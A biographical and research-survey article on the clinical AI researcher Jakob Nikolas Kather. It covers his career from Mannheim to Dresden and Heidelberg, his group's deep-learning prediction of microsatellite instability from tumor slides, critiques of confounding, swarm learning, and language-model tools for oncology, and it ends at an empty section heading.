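# Jakob Nikolas Kather: career and research in clinical AI

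## Training, posts and honors

Jakob Nikolas Kather is a German physician and researcher who applies artificial intelligence to cancer care. He took the chair of Clinical Artificial Intelligence at TU Dresden in June 2022 and moved to Heidelberg in October 2026. He remains affiliated with TU Dresden and with the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health (EKFZ), a joint center of the university and its hospital, according to the center's profile *Prof. Jakob N. Kather*. His group works mainly on cancers of the bowel, stomach, liver and pancreas.

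Four terms recur throughout his work. A tissue slide is a thin slice of tumor that a laboratory stains with two standard dyes, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and scans as an image. *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* (2026), a paper from his group, uses a resolution of half a micrometer per pixel, so one square centimeter of tissue takes up 400 million pixels. Its model takes in tiles only 224 pixels on a side. A biomarker is a measurable feature of a tumor or patient, such as a particular mutation, that helps doctors choose treatment or predict the course of disease. Deep learning is a way of building software in which a network with many layers of adjustable numbers learns patterns from examples instead of following handwritten rules. A large language model is a deep-learning model trained on text that can answer questions and follow written instructions.

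He is best known for an idea that combines the first three of these. In 2019 he and his colleagues reported that deep learning could detect an important biomarker of faulty DNA repair from ordinary slides of stomach and bowel tumors. He began working with language models later.

### Mannheim, Heidelberg, Aachen

Kather studied medicine at the Medical Faculty Mannheim of Heidelberg University from 2009 to 2016. During the last three of those years, he also took a master's degree in medical physics at the same faculty, according to his CV on TU Dresden's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence* page. The state of Baden-Württemberg licensed him as a physician in May 2016.

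That CV lists no computer science degree, although Kather Lab's home page, *Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, calls him "a physician and computer scientist". "Computer scientist" fits his later posts better than his studies. He held appointments in both medicine and computer science at Dresden, according to *Jakob Kather*, a profile from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), and he signed a 2024 editorial for a German medical journal as a member of both faculties.

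Kather holds the title Dr. med., the German medical doctorate, but his CV gives neither a date nor a thesis subject for it. The CV lists student scholarships, including support from a research consortium on how blood vessels develop and remodel. His thesis may well have been in that field, but the CV doesn't connect the two.

In his first job, from 2016 to 2018, Kather was both a resident in medical oncology at the National Center for Tumor Diseases (NCT) in Heidelberg and a postdoctoral researcher at the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) in the same city. At the DKFZ, he worked under Dirk Jäger in the Applied Tumor Immunity group. This work relates fairly directly to his later 2019 study, which Jäger co-authored. The biomarker in that study marks tumors that are likely to respond to immunotherapy, which turns the patient's immune system against the cancer.

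In 2018 he moved to the university hospital in Aachen, where he was a resident in gastroenterology, gastrointestinal oncology and intensive care until 2022. From 2019 he also led the Computational Oncology research group there. The group started small, and an early job notice on the Kather Lab's site was for one AI scientist, at PhD or postdoctoral level, to be employed by the gastroenterology clinic, initially for a year.

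In 2021, Kather became a junior professor at RWTH Aachen University, passed his board certification in internal medicine, and started as a visiting associate professor at the University of Leeds in England. German universities grade professorships from W1 to W3, and the Aachen post was a W1 with a promised route to W2. A year later, Dresden appointed him directly to a W3, a full professorship, six years after he had finished medical school.

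Kather is an internist who works in oncology, and whether he should be called an oncologist depends on the definition used. The only board certification on his CV is in internal medicine, and TU Dresden (2022) also called him a specialist in internal medicine in the press release on his appointment. Germany certifies hematology and oncology separately, and his CV lists no such certificate. But he trained on cancer wards in two cities, and both his group and ESMO describe him as a senior physician in medical oncology at Dresden's university hospital.

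### The Dresden chair

Kather took up his chair on June 1, 2022, as its first holder. It is funded by the Else Kröner-Fresenius Foundation, which TU Dresden describes as Germany's largest foundation supporting medicine. The foundation had already put 40 million euros into the EKFZ for the ten years from the center's start in September 2019. In *We welcome Jakob N. Kather as Professor for Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, EKFZ for Digital Health called the arrangement "unique at a medical faculty in Germany", but this claim deserves some caution because it comes from an employer's announcement that makes no comparison with other faculties.

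Kather was to see patients in Medical Clinic I of the university hospital as well as run a laboratory. The clinic's director, Jochen Hampe, was also the EKFZ's scientific spokesperson, so the same person helped lead both the clinical and the research side. Kather said at the time that three steps had to fit together: finding a problem that matters in the clinic, developing an AI method for it, and testing the result on the way to a medical product. He wanted his department involved in all three, including regulation. The EKFZ had filled a neighboring professorship in regulatory science three months earlier.

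The appointment also gave him an institutional base for an idea he had already been practicing in Aachen, that physicians should learn to program and computer scientists should learn enough medicine to recognize a clinical problem worth solving. The reasoning is that hospitals collect huge quantities of images, laboratory values and written notes, but doctors use only part of them when deciding on treatment, and deep learning could extract more. But medicine and data science are both moving quickly and, as his group puts it on TU Dresden's page, "becoming increasingly disconnected", so a person who keeps up with one tends to lose touch with the other. An engineer working alone may then build an accurate model for a question no doctor has, and a doctor with the right question may be unable to tell whether a model answers it.

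Even if that diagnosis is right, training one person in both fields may not be the best remedy. Pairing a physician with an engineer takes far less training time, and few residents could copy Kather's own three years of parallel study. His group does some of both. Jan Clusmann, a physician who joined in 2023, taught himself to program. Xiaofeng Jiang, a surgeon, writes Python and works on radiology images. Jan Niehues already had a doctorate in physics when he enrolled as a medical student, and he trains other members in programming. Kather Lab's *Team* page also lists a good number of pure computer scientists, several with a second supervisor in a computer science department.

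Kather asks less of doctors outside his group. In 2025 he published a German textbook with Springer Nature, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin – für Ärztinnen und Ärzte* (Artificial Intelligence in Medicine, for Physicians). According to EKFZ for Digital Health, it explains the principles of AI, its use in clinics and research, and the ethical and legal questions. His idea is that every doctor should understand the tools and some should be able to build them, and understanding is much easier to spread.

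### The group and its collaborators

Kather's Aachen group moved with him to Dresden, according to a photo caption in *Neuer Professor der Hochschulmedizin Dresden nutzt Künstliche Intelligenz zur Entscheidungsfindung*, a notice from the German science news service idw. Two of the group's physicians, Hannah Sophie Muti and Chiara Loeffler, had been with him since 2018, before he had the title of group leader. In Dresden the group was also linked to the local cancer center on the hospital campus, according to NCT/UCC's *Clinical Artificial Intelligence* page.

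By about 2024, the date of the latest arrivals on the team page, the group had grown enough to need a layer of management. Zunamys Carrero, a biochemist who joined the leadership in 2022, ran collaborations, staff and strategy. Under her and Kather, six people led teams:

- Omar El Nahhas, a computer scientist, led computational pathology, the analysis of tissue slides by computer.
- Marta Ligero Hernandez, a biomedical engineer, led radiology and its combination with slides and clinical data.
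- Isabella Wiest, a physician at Mannheim's university hospital, led the work on language models and clinical text.
- Michaela Unger, who has a background in molecular biology and computational science, led genomics.
- Oliver Saldanha led decentralized AI, which includes swarm learning, a way for hospitals to train a model together while each keeps its patient data at home.
- Narmin Ghaffari Laleh, a data scientist who joined in 2020, led education.

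An education team is unusual for a laboratory, and it suggests that the cross-training is real. So does trainees' early authorship of major papers. Amelie Echle was a medical doctoral student in Aachen when she became first author of a large 2020 study on bowel cancer slides. Sophia Wagner came from Munich as a summer intern in 2022 and was first author of a multicenter study in *Cancer Cell* the next year. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) presented a language-model system that works through simulated emergency cases in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. The first author, Dyke Ferber, is a physician who programs. The second, Lars Hilgers, had joined the group as a medical student in 2021, and two former interns are also co-authors. These examples show that people in the program end up doing the central work, but not whether cross-trained physicians do better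 research than a well-matched pair of specialists would.

Several senior researchers outside the group have worked with Kather for years. In medical research, the last author is conventionally the senior scientist responsible for the project. Tom Luedde, a physician whom the team page places at University Hospital Düsseldorf, was last author on the 2019 study and on a 2020 study across many cancer types. On Echle's 2020 paper, Kather Lab's *Selected publications* lists Kather last and Luedde further up. Author lists are the main public evidence of who did what, though they are imprecise, and this order is about as clear a sign of Kather's scientific independence as they can give. The two continued to work together, and Luedde supervises Tobias Seraphin, an associate member of Kather's group who uses AI to predict the course of liver disease.

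Alexander Pearson, an oncologist at the University of Chicago, was second author of the 2019 study and a co-author of Echle's paper. Heike Grabsch and Philip Quirke are pathologists, who examine slides and supply the reference diagnosis for this kind of research. Grabsch worked on the 2019 study and both 2020 studies. Quirke, who works in Leeds, worked on Echle's paper and was second author of the group's 2022 paper on swarm learning. His involvement is also some evidence that Kather's visiting post in Leeds involved active collaboration, and the Leeds Biomedical Research Centre was still funding Kather in September 2026.

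Daniel Truhn, of the radiology department at Aachen's university hospital, co-supervises Jiang's doctoral work on predicting survival in bowel cancer. He also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Ferber and colleagues, as did Dirk Jäger, whose group Kather had joined as a postdoc a decade earlier.

### The return to Heidelberg

Jäger's name on that paper is one sign that Kather never entirely left Heidelberg. In the disclosures for *Colon cancer*, a lecture from his Aachen years, he named the university hospitals of both Aachen and Heidelberg as employers. In *Dr. KI statt Dr. med.?* (2023), he named Dresden and Heidelberg. The program for DKFZ's *83rd Heidelberg Grand Round*, held on July 16, 2026, already listed Heidelberg University Hospital and the Heidelberg NCT alongside his Dresden affiliation. The move in October 2026 therefore looks more like a change in emphasis between two existing affiliations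 than a fresh start.

His new post is less certain. EKFZ for Digital Health reports his "transition to Heidelberg" but does not give his title or institute. A natural candidate is the full professorship of artificial intelligence in medicine that Heidelberg's medical faculty advertised in 2025, with applications due by June 16. According to the notice, *W3-Professur für „Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin“*, the new professor would build and lead an institute of the same name, which the faculty wanted as the core of a future Center for Digital Health. The duties covered research, teaching and patient care, and the faculty expected close work with companies and start-ups.

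The requirements closely match Kather's record. Applicants needed a medical degree, a university degree in a scientific or technical subject, recognition as a medical specialist, and a record of winning large outside grants, preferably European ones. He has the medical physics degree, the 2021 certification and a grant from the European Research Council. The timing is also plausible, since German professorial appointments often take a year or more. But the notice contains no names, and it remains unconfirmed that he holds this chair or directs the new institute.

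Kather remains affiliated with both the university and the EKFZ in Dresden, and the September 2026 paper from his group gives a Dresden address for correspondence. His affiliation could be active or only nominal. The EKFZ's profile does not specify whether he keeps the chair, whether he still treats patients in Dresden, or how many of the group are going with him.

### Prizes, grants and offices

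Most of Kather's prizes came soon after the 2019 study. In 2020 he received the German Society for Internal Medicine's Theodor Frerichs Award for research in internal medicine. In 2021 he received the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize, which the German Research Foundation and the federal research ministry award to early-career researchers in any discipline. It is probably his most significant honor, because candidates come from well beyond medicine.

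His other main awards come from more specialized organizations. In 2021 he won the German Cancer Prevention Award in the category for young investigators, given by the DKFZ and the Manfred Lautenschläger Foundation. In 2022 he won the Thannhauser Award, the German gastroenterology society's prize for research in that specialty. In 2025 he won the Felix Burda Award in the category for medicine and science, from a foundation that campaigns for the prevention of bowel cancer. He had also won a smaller prize for bowel cancer prevention in 2020. Three of these four awards are for prevention, although his best-known research concerns tumors that patients already have. He also works directly on prevention, with funding until 2028 from PEARL, a federal project on preventing bowel cancer in younger people.

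Kather's research funding began with start-up money from his university in Aachen in 2019. In 2020 he received a Max Eder grant from the charity German Cancer Aid, and the federal health ministry began supporting DEEP LIVER, a consortium on liver disease. He later won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for his project NADIR. Starting Grants go to individual researchers building an independent program, and applicants from every field compete for them across Europe.

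By September 2026, the acknowledgments in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology* listed well over a dozen funded projects. The federal research ministry funded nine of them, including PEARL, TANGERINE and DECIPHER-M. The European Union's Horizon Europe program funded ODELIA, a consortium for decentralized medical AI, and GENIAL, which deals with liver cancer. German Cancer Aid funded DECADE, and the US-based Breast Cancer Research Foundation funded BELLADONNA. Many of these projects are consortia, in which a group receives one share of the money and depends on partners for patients and data, so the length of the list is a better guide to how many networks Kather belongs to than to the size of his budget.

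In January 2026, Kather Lab listed Kather as an editor at four journals: *Annals of Oncology*, *npj Precision Oncology*, *Cancer Research Communications* and ESMO's journal for real-world data and digital oncology. He sat on the program committees for the 2026 annual meeting of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) and, from 2025 to 2027, for ESMO's AI congress. In July 2026, the AACR still listed him among its office holders, under his Dresden title.

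As of September 2025, he also chaired the artificial intelligence working group of the German Society of Hematology and Oncology and belonged to the AACR's pathology task force and ESMO's working group on real-world data and digital health. The ESMO connection has had the most visible results so far, as he is last author on two sets of European guidance on AI in oncology from 2025.

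## Predicting tumor genetics from tissue slides

Kather became known for arguing that an ordinary tissue slide contains enough information to predict some of a tumor's genetic features. Every patient with bowel cancer already has such a slide, because a pathologist needs one to make the diagnosis. Genetic tests cost extra and can take days or weeks, and many patients never get them. If software could estimate the result from the slide, hospitals could identify more patients who need a particular test or would benefit from a particular drug.

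A January 2019 study laid the groundwork, though it predicted survival rather than genetics. In *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*, Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019) trained a network to sort small image patches into nine kinds of tissue, such as tumor, muscle, fat and the connective tissue around a cancer. It correctly sorted about 94 percent of patches from 25 new patients. They then combined its outputs for five kinds of tissue into a "deep stroma score".

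The researchers tested the score on 500 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor data. Patients with a high score died at about twice the rate of those with a low score, after adjustment for age, sex and stage. Among 409 patients from DACHS, a study of bowel cancer in southwestern Germany, those with a high score died at 1.63 times the rate of those with a low score. The German result is a fairer test because the researchers had tuned the score on TCGA. Its uncertainty range was 1.14 to 2.33, so the true effect could be fairly small.

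### What MSI and AUC measure

The better-known 2019 study concerns a genetic feature called microsatellite instability, or MSI. Cells have a repair system that corrects copying errors in their DNA, and some tumors have lost it. Errors then build up in microsatellites, which are short stretches of repeated DNA (reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, 2026). About 15 percent of stomach and bowel tumors have MSI. These tumors often respond to checkpoint inhibitors, a type of immunotherapy that does little for most other patients with these cancers. MSI can also be the first sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer.

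Laboratories test for MSI genetically or by staining the tissue to see whether any of four repair proteins is missing. Guidelines recommend testing every patient with bowel cancer, but many hospitals test only some because of the cost, according to *Clinical-Grade Detection of Microsatellite Instability in Colorectal Tumors by Deep Learning* (Echle, Grabsch and colleagues, 2020).

Pathologists already knew that tumors with MSI often contain many immune cells, produce mucus and look poorly organized, so there was good reason to expect that a slide would show signs of MSI. But they couldn't judge these features by eye reliably enough to make a diagnosis.

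Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. The model gives each tumor a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tumor with MSI scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUC measures only the ranking, so an AUC of 0.90 doesn't mean the model is right 90 percent of the time. To use the model, someone has to choose the score above which it flags a tumor. Sensitivity is the share of tumors with MSI that it flags, and specificity is the share of tumors without MSI that it doesn't flag.

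### From slide to prediction

Kather, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning can predict microsatellite instability directly from histology in gastrointestinal cancer*, went from slide to prediction in four steps:

1. A first network finds the tumor. The researchers trained it on 11,977 small images that people had labeled as tumor or as one of two kinds of normal tissue, and it told them apart with an AUC above 0.99.
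2. Software cuts the tumor into square tiles, each 256 micrometers on a side, and adjusts their colors to a common standard, because laboratories stain slides differently. One group of 360 patients yielded 93,408 tiles, or about 260 per patient.
3. A second network gives each tile a score for MSI. It had already learned from everyday photographs, and the researchers retrained only its last ten layers. During training, every tile carried its patient's laboratory result, whether or not that tile showed anything unusual. Nobody told the network what MSI looks like.
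4. The share of tiles that the network classifies as MSI becomes the patient's score.

The fourth step matters because a single tile is weak evidence. In one test group, tiles from MSI tumors had a median score of 0.61 and tiles from stable tumors had a median of 0.29, but the scores overlapped a lot.

The AUC varied considerably between groups of patients:

| Patients tested | Number | AUC (95% interval) |
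|---|---|---|
| TCGA, stomach cancer | 99 | 0.81 (0.69–0.90) |
| TCGA, bowel cancer, frozen tissue | 109 | 0.84 (0.73–0.91) |
| TCGA, bowel cancer, standard preserved tissue | 100 | 0.77 (0.62–0.87) |
| TCGA, cancer of the uterus | 110 | 0.75 (0.63–0.83) |
| DACHS, bowel cancer, Germany | 378 | 0.84 (0.72–0.92) |
| Yokohama, stomach cancer, Japan | 185 | 0.69 (0.52–0.82) |

The DACHS result is the strongest evidence because DACHS was an external cohort, a group of patients whose data were not used in training. The TCGA patients came from the same collection as the training slides. Yokohama was also an external cohort, but the lower end of its interval is close to chance. About 80 percent of the stomach cancer patients in the training collection were non-Asian, and stomach cancer in Asia looks different under the microscope and takes a different course. Kather and colleagues concluded that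 a model may not work beyond the cancer type and ethnicity it was trained on, and called for larger training sets and prospective tests.

They also checked what the network was responding to. High-scoring areas tended to be poorly organized and full of immune cells, which fits what pathologists know about MSI. But microsatellite-stable tumors can look like that too, and later objections built on this point.

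### Larger cohorts and newer networks

An AUC of 0.84 was a strong first result but too low for clinical use, and the obvious way to improve it was to train on more patients. Echle and colleagues collected 8,836 tumors from Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. They trained on 6,406 of them and kept 771 surgical specimens from Yorkshire for the main test. The AUC was 0.92 within the training collection and 0.95 on the Yorkshire specimens, rising to 0.96 after color correction.

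The variety of the training data seems to have mattered as much as its quantity. A model trained only on DACHS reached 0.92 on other DACHS patients but 0.71 on British patients. With the cohorts combined, performance leveled off at about 5,000 patients. Few hospitals can gather slides from that many patients in one place, a problem that swarm learning addresses.

In the Yorkshire material, the AUC fell to 0.78 on biopsies, the small samples that doctors take before surgery. Training on biopsies raised it to 0.89. Since then, trials have shown good results from giving immunotherapy before surgery to patients with MSI, so doctors increasingly need to know a tumor's MSI status when a biopsy is the only tissue they have.

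In *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology*, Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2023) changed both the network and the amount of data. They used transformers, the design behind language models, which relate each part of an input to all the others. The new method processed all the tiles from a slide together, whereas the 2019 method scored each tile separately and then counted the results. It also no longer needed a separate step to find the tumor. The study covered over 13,000 patients in 16 cohorts.

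When Wagner's team trained the transformer on the same four cohorts that Echle's team had used, the AUC on surgical specimens in Yorkshire rose only from 0.96 to 0.97. The transformer's main advantages were that it needed only 250 training patients to pass an AUC of 0.90 and lost much less accuracy when it moved to a new cohort. It also reached an AUC of 0.92 on biopsies in Yorkshire and 0.86 on those in Mainz, although it had trained only on surgical specimens. Some of that improvement over Echle's 0.78 may come from the larger training set.

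Wagner and colleagues also reported a sensitivity of 0.99 and a negative predictive value above 0.99, meaning that over 99 percent of the tumors the model classified as stable were stable. About 86 percent of all the Yorkshire tumors were stable, which makes a high negative predictive value easier to achieve.

The company Owkin had already won European approval in 2022 for MSIntuit, a tool that detects MSI from surgical slides.

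In work from 2025 and 2026, good models reach an AUC of roughly 0.90 to 0.98, but they perform worse on patients from new sources. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported an AUC of 0.98 in *Deepath-MSI*, which used 5,070 slides. On patients from routine practice, their model had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 91 percent. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 19 studies in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer*. They found a sensitivity of 0.93 in external cohorts but a specificity of only 0.71, compared with a specificity of 0.86 on patients from the same source as the training data. A hospital that installs such a model should therefore expect more false alarms than the model's developers saw.

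### What happens to 1,000 tumors

Loukopoulou, Koliarakis and Tsiaoussis (2026), in *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, cite a meta-analysis of 30 studies with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.86. Suppose 150 of 1,000 bowel tumors have MSI. A model with those figures would flag 135 of them and miss 15. It would also wrongly flag 119 of the 850 stable tumors, so only 53 percent of the 254 flagged tumors would have MSI.

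The model would be a poor replacement for the laboratory test. Doctors who relied on it alone could give immunotherapy to some of the 119 patients whose tumors are unlikely to respond, and withhold it from some of the 15 who might benefit. The model looks much better as a first filter, because the laboratory then tests 254 tumors instead of 1,000 and catches nearly all of the false alarms. But this approach still misses the 15 patients, because the laboratory doesn't test their tumors.

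A lower threshold would miss fewer patients but require more laboratory tests. The table applies four published results to the same 1,000 tumors. Because the results come from different models and patients, the table shows the range of possible trade-offs and doesn't rank the models.

| Source of the figures | Sensitivity | Specificity | MSI tumors missed | False alarms | Laboratory tests needed |
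|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loukopoulou and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.86 | 15 | 119 | 254 |
| Li and colleagues, external cohorts | 0.93 | 0.71 | 11 | 247 | 386 |
| Feng and colleagues, routine practice | 0.95 | 0.91 | 8 | 77 | 219 |
| Echle and colleagues, Yorkshire | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2 | 357 | 505 |

For screening, the last row is arguably the most attractive. It still halves the laboratory's work and loses only one or two patients.

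Whether the filter is worth using depends on how many patients the hospital already tests. If it tests everyone, the filter saves time and money but misses some patients whom the laboratory tests would have caught. If it tests hardly anyone, nearly every patient the filter finds would otherwise have been missed. The laboratory tests also make errors. Echle's team cites guideline estimates of 94 percent sensitivity and 88 percent specificity for protein staining.

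Kather's group has become more modest about this over time. In 2020, Echle and colleagues left open the use of their system for both pre-screening and definitive testing, the latter especially where money is short. In 2022, Echle, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues called their system a pre-screening tool in the subtitle of *Artificial intelligence for detection of microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer*. Wagner's team likewise proposed a filter, with a laboratory test for every tumor it flags.

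### Recognizing the hospital

A model may score well for reasons unrelated to the tumor. Kather coauthored one of the main papers on this problem, *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021). The team trained networks to identify which hospital had sent a slide to TCGA. The networks did this almost perfectly across six cancer types, with average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998. Hospitals differ in their stains, scanners and patients, and standard color correction didn't remove the signal.

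This becomes a problem when hospitals also differ in the share of their patients who have the feature of interest. If most tumors from one hospital have a certain mutation, a network can appear to detect the mutation by recognizing that hospital's stain. The usual test won't reveal this error if slides from the same hospital appear in both training and testing.

Howard and colleagues therefore put all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set. The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across 58 features, and the networks could no longer detect 20 of the 56 features they had seemed able to predict.

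The 2019 MSI study divided its TCGA data by patient, so its TCGA results are open to this objection. Its DACHS result and the Yorkshire results are much less open to it because those slides came from outside the training collection. External testing deals with most of the hospital problem, at least for MSI in bowel cancer.

### Correlated features

External testing doesn't help much if the misleading signal is in the tumor itself. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that many models detect features that tend to accompany a biomarker without isolating the biomarker itself. They analyzed 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial (uterine lining) cancer.

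Their main example is the gene BRAF. Bowel tumors with MSI often have a BRAF mutation, and MSI changes how a tumor looks. A network trained to find BRAF mutations can therefore do well by detecting signs of MSI, but it will misclassify a tumor that has only one of the two. This matters for treatment because MSI is a reason to use immunotherapy, while the common BRAF mutation is a reason to use a different combination of drugs.

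To test for this, Dawood's team measured accuracy within groups of patients who shared another characteristic. A model that had isolated its target should be about as accurate within each group as it is overall, but many were noticeably less accurate. In endometrial cancer, one model predicted mutations in the gene TP53 with an AUC of 0.83 across all patients but 0.77 among those with high-grade tumors, whose cells look most abnormal. In a second cohort, the AUC was 0.61 overall and 0.53 among high-grade tumors.

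That model used a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. This one was trained on 330,000 slides, so the problem doesn't seem to go away with bigger networks, as the team told its reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*.

They also compared the networks with a simpler predictor, tumor grade, which pathologists already record. For some biomarkers, grade alone gave an accuracy of about 75 percent, and deep learning reached just over 80 percent, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. A gain of that size may not justify a new tool.

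MSI in bowel cancer probably stands up to this criticism better than most targets. In their replies to reviewers, Dawood's team report substantial drops in performance for MSI too when they separate patients by BRAF status. But Echle and colleagues had already run the same check on their much larger bowel cancer collection in 2020. They found an AUC of 0.86 in tumors with a BRAF mutation and 0.91 in those without, so the model was clearly detecting more than BRAF status.

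Kather's group published a similar finding about six months before Dawood's paper. In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained one transformer to predict many genetic changes at once, using slides from 1,912 patients in seven cohorts. In the main external test, it predicted MSI with an AUC of 0.93. It also did well on genes that often mutate in MSI tumors, such as RNF43 (0.86), but less well on KRAS (0.65), which mutates more often in microsatellite-stable tumors.

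When the team looked only at microsatellite-stable tumors, the model predicted individual genes much less well, with AUCs falling to between 0.60 and 0.70. It had been relying heavily on the general appearance of tumors with microsatellite instability (MSI). Gustav and colleagues wrote that researchers should reinterpret past results in light of this finding, presumably including some of the group's own.

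The two teams mostly agree on the facts but describe them differently. Dawood's team calls the shared appearance a confounder, an accompanying factor that misleads the model. Gustav's team calls it "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder", meaning that MSI and its accompanying mutations produce one appearance that is a real part of the tumor's biology.

Gustav's description seems right for MSI, since the model responds to visible features that pathologists associate with MSI. It doesn't help much for BRAF, because a doctor choosing a BRAF drug needs to know the tumor's BRAF status, and a model can respond to a real biological pattern and still predict that status incorrectly.

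### Whether correlation is enough

The two sides are closer on practical use than the dispute suggests. Gustav's team proposes using the models for low-cost pre-screening, particularly where money for sequencing is short. Dawood's team rejects them as substitutes for molecular testing but accepts them, with caution, for deciding whom to test first. The main question is whether a dependable correlation is good enough for that purpose.

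In principle, a filter can rely on a correlation with MSI, just as a fever can be a good reason to test for an infection without revealing which one it is. But the correlation has to hold for the patients being tested, and the errors that matter most are missed cases. Gustav's team found some MSI tumors that scored low because they lacked the typical appearance. A hospital might accept a few such misses if they were scattered at random, but if they clustered in one group of patients, the filter would repeatedly fail that group while its average performance stayed excellent.

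Wagner's team applied a preset threshold to biopsies from two places and found a sensitivity of 0.98 in Yorkshire but 0.91 in Mainz. About one in ten of the Mainz tumors that the model classified as MSI-negative actually had MSI. Echle's team lacked the data to compare inherited with non-inherited MSI, or patients of different ethnic backgrounds. Only 33 of the 1,912 patients in Gustav's study identified as Asian, so it does little to answer the question that the Yokohama result raised in 2019.

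The studies from Kather's group described here all used stored slides from past patients. In a prospective test, researchers would fix the model and its threshold first, then run it on slides from every new patient at several hospitals. Every patient would also have the laboratory test, including those the model cleared, to show how many MSI cases it missed. The researchers would need to report sensitivity separately by BRAF status, tumor grade, ethnicity, sample type and inherited or non-inherited MSI, with enough MSI cases in each group to make the figures meaningful. They should also check whether the model predicts MSI better than a simple rule based on tumor grade.

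Good results would show that the filter is safe to use. Loukopoulou and colleagues treat whether it helps patients as a separate question from accuracy. Showing that it does would require a trial that compares hospitals with and without the filter and counts how many people with MSI receive the right treatment.

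## Shared training, language models and agents in cancer care

Kather expects oncology to move from single-purpose tools, such as models that detect MSI on a slide, to general systems that read a patient's records, consult treatment guidelines and run other software, including slide models. He also thinks hospitals can build and run much of this without giving up their patients' data. In *Guidelines for AI in Oncology*, his slides for a talk at the US National Academies, Kather (2026) places single-purpose deep learning in the 2010s, general language models around 2023 and AI agents in 2025. An AI agent is a language model that can plan a series of steps and use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, to carry them out.

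### Training together without pooling slides

Hospitals need to pool their patients' data to train a good MSI model, but sending slides to a central collection raises legal and practical problems, especially across borders. In federated learning, each hospital trains its own copy of a model and shares only the weights, the numbers the model has learned. But a central coordinator combines the weights and can end up controlling the finished model, including its commercial use.

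Swarm learning removes the coordinator. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced the term in 2021 for models that detected COVID-19, tuberculosis, leukemia and lung disease, according to *Privacy-preserving decentralized learning methods for biomedical applications*. Saldanha, Quirke and colleagues (2022), in *Swarm learning for decentralized artificial intelligence in cancer histopathology*, brought the method to tissue slides. Training repeats four steps:

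1. Each site trains its copy of the network on its own slides for a short while.
2. The sites send each other their weights. The slides stay where they are.
3. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, picks one site to average the weights. It can pick a different site next time.
4. Every site continues training from the average.

Sites with few patients would normally finish training first. In the weighted version, these sites go through their data more often so that all sites finish together, and their model weights count for less in the average.

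The team put data from three groups of bowel cancer patients on separate computers: 661 patients from Northern Ireland, 2,448 from the German DACHS study and 632 from TCGA. They tested the models on data from British patients in QUASAR, a chemotherapy trial.

| Training data | AUC for BRAF mutation | AUC for MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland only | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DACHS only | 0.73 | No significant difference from swarm |
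| TCGA only | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| All three, pooled on one computer | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| All three, weighted swarm | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The swarm model did as well as the pooled one. Its small lead on BRAF is best treated as a tie, because the team made many comparisons without correcting for them. In a second test, on MSI in patients from Yorkshire, both models reached 0.89.

For MSI prediction, though, joining clearly helped the two smaller sites but not the largest, so large hospitals may have less reason to take part. Swarm learning also predicted MSI less well than training on pooled data when each site had 200 patients or fewer.

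The slides stay at each hospital, but the shared model weights carry some information about them, and an attacker might work out whether a particular patient was in the training data. Adding random noise to the weights can limit this risk, but Saldanha and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't run the system inside real hospital networks, which they expected to take a lot of practical work.

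*Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer* also reports that swarm training matched pooled training in stomach cancer, with an AUC of 0.81 for MSI. Its patients came from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US, so it doesn't address the weak result in Yokohama.

### Guidelines and patient records

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date, and it sometimes makes things up. One remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of trusted documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A hospital can update the system by replacing a document, and a doctor can check the answer against the original text.

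Dyke Ferber and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and oncology guidelines in a 2024 paper in *NEJM AI*. In a post on X, *GPT-4 API to answer medical oncology questions based on guidelines*, Kather (2024) wrote that earlier studies had called language models unsuited to oncology, "but our data debunk these claims!" That is a fair reply to anyone who had tested only a bare model. He went further and called such systems very good at medical decision-making in oncology. This is harder to accept from this kind of test, because the answer to a guideline question is in a document, whereas a patient may have two illnesses, a missing test result and a strong preference about treatment.

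Patient records contain personal details such as names, dates and addresses. In 2025, Isabella Wiest and others in Kather's group published a free tool that removes these details using language models small enough to run where patients are treated. They compared several models from the Llama and Mistral families. The tool returns the cleaned report with a table of everything it identified as personal, so a person can check the result. Users don't need advanced programming skills.

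Checking matters because a single missed name can identify a patient, and deleting too much can remove the medical facts that made the record useful. Hospital data include more than text. In *The Multimodal Anonymizer*, Hirsch, Ten and colleagues (2026) describe a later system from another group that also runs entirely on local computers but handles several kinds of data and records that span years.

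### The oncology agent

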